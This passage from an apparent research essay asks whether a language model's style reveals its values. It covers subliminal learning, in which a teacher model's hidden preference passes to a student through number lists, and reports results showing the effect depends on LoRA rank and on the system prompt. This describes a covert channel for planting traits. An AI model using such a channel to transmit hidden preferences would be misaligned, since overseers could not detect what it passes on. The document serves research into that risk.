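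The three views are compatible. The existing evidence best fits separate learning for word choice in ordinary preference tuning and shared causes for SFT on another model's answers. For neutrality and hedging, any measurement of values will also partly measure style.

### Values without visible style

A model can also pass on a preference through data that contains no prose, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests when it works. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. A student model trained on the remaining numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the word never appeared in its training data.

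If this happened often in ordinary post-training, style would be a poor guide to values, because a model could acquire a teacher's preferences without any detectable trace of the teacher's writing. The evidence suggests the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and learns a small correction to it. The correction's "rank" limits its complexity. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, the share depended heavily on the rank.

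| Rank of the correction | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network instead. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, removing the prompt used in training lowered the share from 50.4% to 12.9%.

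Bhatia and colleagues trained whole networks, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain their results. It also doesn't seem to explain the traits that Gemini 3 Flash picked up from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it should require a teacher and student that started from the same initial network, and these two didn't. Still, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. A preference could therefore still spread through data that looks unrelated to it.

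### What word counts can reveal

Word and grammar statistics are good evidence of whose text a model learned from. Jang and colleagues could identify DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher from sequences of parts of speech, even after much further training. If researchers know something about the teacher's values, such a match gives them a reason to look for those values in the new model. For example, if a new model writes like GPT-3.5, they could check whether it also refuses to discuss abortion.

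Overused words can sometimes also show which preferences shaped a model, but less reliably, because a word can spread without anyone preferring it. OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a particular reward only because it could examine its own training data and rewards. An outsider who counted those mentions would not have known whether users, raters or a single personality setting had encouraged them.

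These statistics can't show what a model will favour in a decision. The two Llama models that DPO pushed to opposite positions on abortion could have nearly the same frequencies of "crucial", em dashes and participial clauses. A developer can also remove most of a model's overused phrases without changing the training data that shaped its opinions, so human-sounding prose isn't evidence that a model's values are closer to people's.

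Even stated opinions do not reliably predict decisions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives peer review as an example of decisions that may already be changing. An earlier analysis had attributed 21% of the peer reviews at a large 2026 machine-learning conference to language models. These reviews scored papers a full point higher on average than human reviews did. They also put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. Reviewers who use a model may be more generous anyway, or may review different papers, so the models may not have caused the difference. Counting words such as "delve" would not have revealed this difference in what reviews reward.

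### A study that would link style and values

To test the connection directly, researchers could train several copies of one SFT checkpoint on preference pairs that each differ in only one respect. They would use the same prompts, algorithm and learning rate for every copy, and repeat each run with different random seeds.

| What distinguishes chosen from rejected answers | Result that would connect style and values |
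|---|---|
| Word choice, with the same position and the same confidence | Stances or decisions change |
| Hedging, with the same conclusion | Decisions change as well as stance labels |
| Position, with closely matched wording | Word frequencies change on unrelated subjects |

After training, every copy would write on neutral subjects, answer questions about values and make decisions that don't allow hedging. For example, a copy might divide a fixed budget between roads and emissions cuts, or choose one of two grant applications. If training on word choice left stances and decisions unchanged, that would be good evidence that models learn style and values separately. If training on hedging changed the stance labels but not the decisions, the apparent drift in values would mostly be a change in how the model expresses its views.

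The study would need more questions than Bhatia and colleagues used for each topic. Suppose the change in stance varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 50 questions, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.12. To have the same chance of detecting a change of 0.05, they would need roughly 280 questions.

A further experiment could test whether style and values change for the same reasons in SFT. Two teacher models with different styles and opinions would answer the same prompts, and each would then rewrite the other's answers in its own style without changing the position. Training the same base model separately on each of the four sets of answers would show whether its values depend on the positions in the answers or on their style. People would have to check the rewrites, since models asked for light edits sometimes change the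 argument. Sun and colleagues found that a model's text stays recognisable after another model rewrites it, so some of the original style would probably survive.
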